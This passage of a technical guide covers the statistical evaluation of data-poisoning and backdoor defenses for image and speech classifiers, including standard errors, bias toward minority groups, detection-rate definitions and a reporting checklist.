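The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. Schwarzschild and colleagues report ranges that fit the standard error formula. They sampled a new target, a new set of photos and one of ten trained networks for each trial. They give Feature Collision's baseline as 92.00 ± 2.71, and 2.71 is the standard error for 92 successes in 100 trials.

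If two filters leave attack success rates of 10% and 11%, each measured over 100 trials, the standard errors are 3.0 and 3.1 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.3 points, so a one-point gap doesn't show which filter is better. For a true one-point gap to equal two standard errors, each filter would need about 7,500 trials.

| Trials | Standard error at 50% success | Standard error at 10% success | Highest plausible rate after no successes |
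|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 6.7 points | 13.9% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.3% |

The formula gives a standard error of zero when no attack succeeds, so the last column shows the true success rate at which that many failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. In the 2021 comparison, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering both cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate to 0%, but over 20 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 14%. Both still worked in that test, because the undefended rate was 100%. The 0.3-point gap between EPIC-0.2 and adversarial poisoning at 40 epochs is too small to rank the two, because the standard error over 100 trials is about one point at success rates near 1%.

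Han and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope on TinyImageNet with 20 poisoned datasets and a pixel limit of 8. The attack succeeded on 6 datasets with no defense, 2 with their own filter, 4 with DeepKNN, 5 with confusion training, 6 with EPIC and 10 with Meta-Sift. The two-thirds reduction with their filter and the increase with Meta-Sift are each a difference of 4 datasets out of 20. Both differences are smaller than two standard errors, so neither is strong evidence that the defense changed the attack's success rate.

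Evaluators can get more information from the same trials by running every filter on the same poisoned datasets and counting the datasets where the outcome changed. Suppose Han and colleagues' filter stopped four attacks that had succeeded without it and let through none that had failed. If the filter had no effect and changes were equally likely in both directions, all four changes would be in the same direction one time in eight, so this would still be weak evidence. The accuracy results are much firmer because each one averages over thousands of test images and 20 networks. EPIC's drop from 61.5% to 55.7% is many times larger than the variation between runs.

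Backdoor studies have this problem too, because testing one network on thousands of triggered images gives a precise estimate only for that network. When Abad and colleagues repeated the same BadNets test ten times on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A backdoor result therefore needs several training runs. The standard error of their average is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs.

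### Accuracy on small groups

A filter removes unusual examples, including some clean ones, and average accuracy can hide the resulting drop in accuracy on unusual clean data. Suppose 10% of the photos in a class are unusual, and filtering lowers accuracy on these from 80% to 70% while accuracy on the others stays at 96%. The class average falls by only one point, from 94.4% to 93.4%.

In *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) evaluated several defenses on robustness to poison and on a new measure of harm to sub-populations. They found that many defenses improved robustness but reduced fairness, and recommend including such a measure in standard evaluations.

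Armory's *Poisoning* (2022), the documentation for a software test bed, explains how an evaluator can compute measures of this kind. A separate pre-trained network turns every image into features, and the software splits each class into typical images and outliers according to how well they fit a cluster. For the two parts C₁ and C₂ of a class, the filter bias is

f(C₁)/|C₁| − f(C₂)/|C₂|

where f counts the images that the filter removed. Model bias uses the same formula with the number of images that the trained model classifies correctly. Both run from −1 to 1, and zero means equal treatment. If a filter removes 2% of the typical images and 20% of the outliers, the filter bias is −0.18. With 4,500 typical images and 500 outliers, the false positive rate for the class would be only 3.8%.

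Feature-based filters will probably do badly on this measure, since they also look for outliers in features. The split may not match any group that people care about, and the documentation describes it as one possible concept of majority and minority.

Another of Armory's measures compares how the wrongly removed images are spread over the classes with how the clean data is spread. The documentation defines it as

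exp(Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ))

where pᵢ is class i's share of the false positives and qᵢ its share of the clean data. It says that the values run from 0 to 1, but this formula never gives less than 1, so the exponent must be missing a minus sign. With the sign added, a filter whose false positives all came from one of ten equal classes would score 0.1, and one that spread them evenly would score 1.

Defenses may harm small classes more than small groups within a class. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may flag minority classes because the network's loss on them is less stable. *Mithridates* (2023) reports a related problem with a defense that chooses training settings that make backdoors harder to learn, rather than filtering data. When the cats in CIFAR-10 were cut to 500 photos, the most resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. The paper's explanation is that a backdoor is itself a rare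 pattern, so a network that ignores rare patterns also learns less about rare classes.

### Poisons caught and attacks stopped

Detection figures need careful reading even before anyone retrains a model. Han and colleagues put 500 poisons into CIFAR-10, and their filter caught more than 480 of them by removing between 769 and 995 images. They report 35.4% to 50.8% false positives, which is the share of removed images that were clean. Most studies define the false positive rate as the share of all clean images that were removed, which would be between 0.55% and 1% here. Meta-Sift removed 1,000 images in every setting and caught at most 105 poisons, while EPIC removed about 9,200 images in transfer learning.

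An attack can succeed even when a filter has a high true positive rate. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) filters recordings of spoken commands, where the trigger is a sound such as a clap or a whistle. The filter removed more than 98% of the poison in most tests and at most 8% of the clean recordings, but a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to raise attack success sharply. In ten filterings that each removed 99% of the poison, 54 poisoned recordings remained, and attack success had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, compared with 0.57 for clean accuracy.

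An attack can also fail when a filter leaves poison in the data. In the half-poisoned test in *TraceGuard*, the filter missed 7.87% of the poison, so about 8% of the remaining data was still poisoned, but the attack succeeded only 4.40% of the time. One possible reason is that the outcome can depend on which poisons remain. Yang and colleagues found that about 40 of 500 poisons were responsible for the success of Witches' Brew.

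An evaluator who lacks the compute to retrain after every filtering could measure attack success at several poison counts without a filter, then look up the success rate for the count that each filter leaves. This would give only a rough estimate, because the poisons that a filter misses are the ones most like clean data, and they may be weaker or stronger than a random selection.

### What a report needs to state

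Abad and colleagues found large gaps in what papers report. About 65% of the defense papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences gave the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% gave clean accuracy. About 5% of all the papers gave running times. For one filter's numbers to be comparable with another's, a report needs to state:

- The number of poisons, their share of the dataset and their share of their class. In Armory, a poisoned fraction of 10% means 10% of one class for a backdoor with changed labels and 10% of the whole dataset for Witches' Brew. On CIFAR-10, that is 500 images or 5,000.
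- The rule that set the threshold, what the defender knew when setting it, and how many examples the filter removed. A filter that knows the poison count has help that a developer won't have.
- The true and false positive rates at that threshold, with their definitions. The area under the curve can accompany them but can't replace them.
- Attack success and clean accuracy without a defense, on the same poisoned data. Armory also includes a perfect filter that removes exactly the poisons, which shows the most that removal could achieve, and a random removal of the same size shows the least that a filter should beat.
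- Results on a dataset with no poison, using a threshold fixed beforehand. Most datasets are probably clean, and a filter that knows the true poison count would remove nothing from them.
- The number of trials and separate training runs, with standard errors. Otherwise a reader can't tell a better filter from a luckier one.
- Accuracy for each class and for unusual examples, because the average hides losses in small groups.
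- The dataset, network, training length and running time, since the order of the filters can change with the first three and a slow filter may be impractical. Three of Abad and colleagues' defenses didn't finish within 10 hours in some tests.
- How the evaluator built the poison, and whether the attacker knew the filter. About 58% of the 183 papers considered an adaptive attacker, and a filter that has faced only fixed attacks may owe its score to a cue that an attacker could remove.
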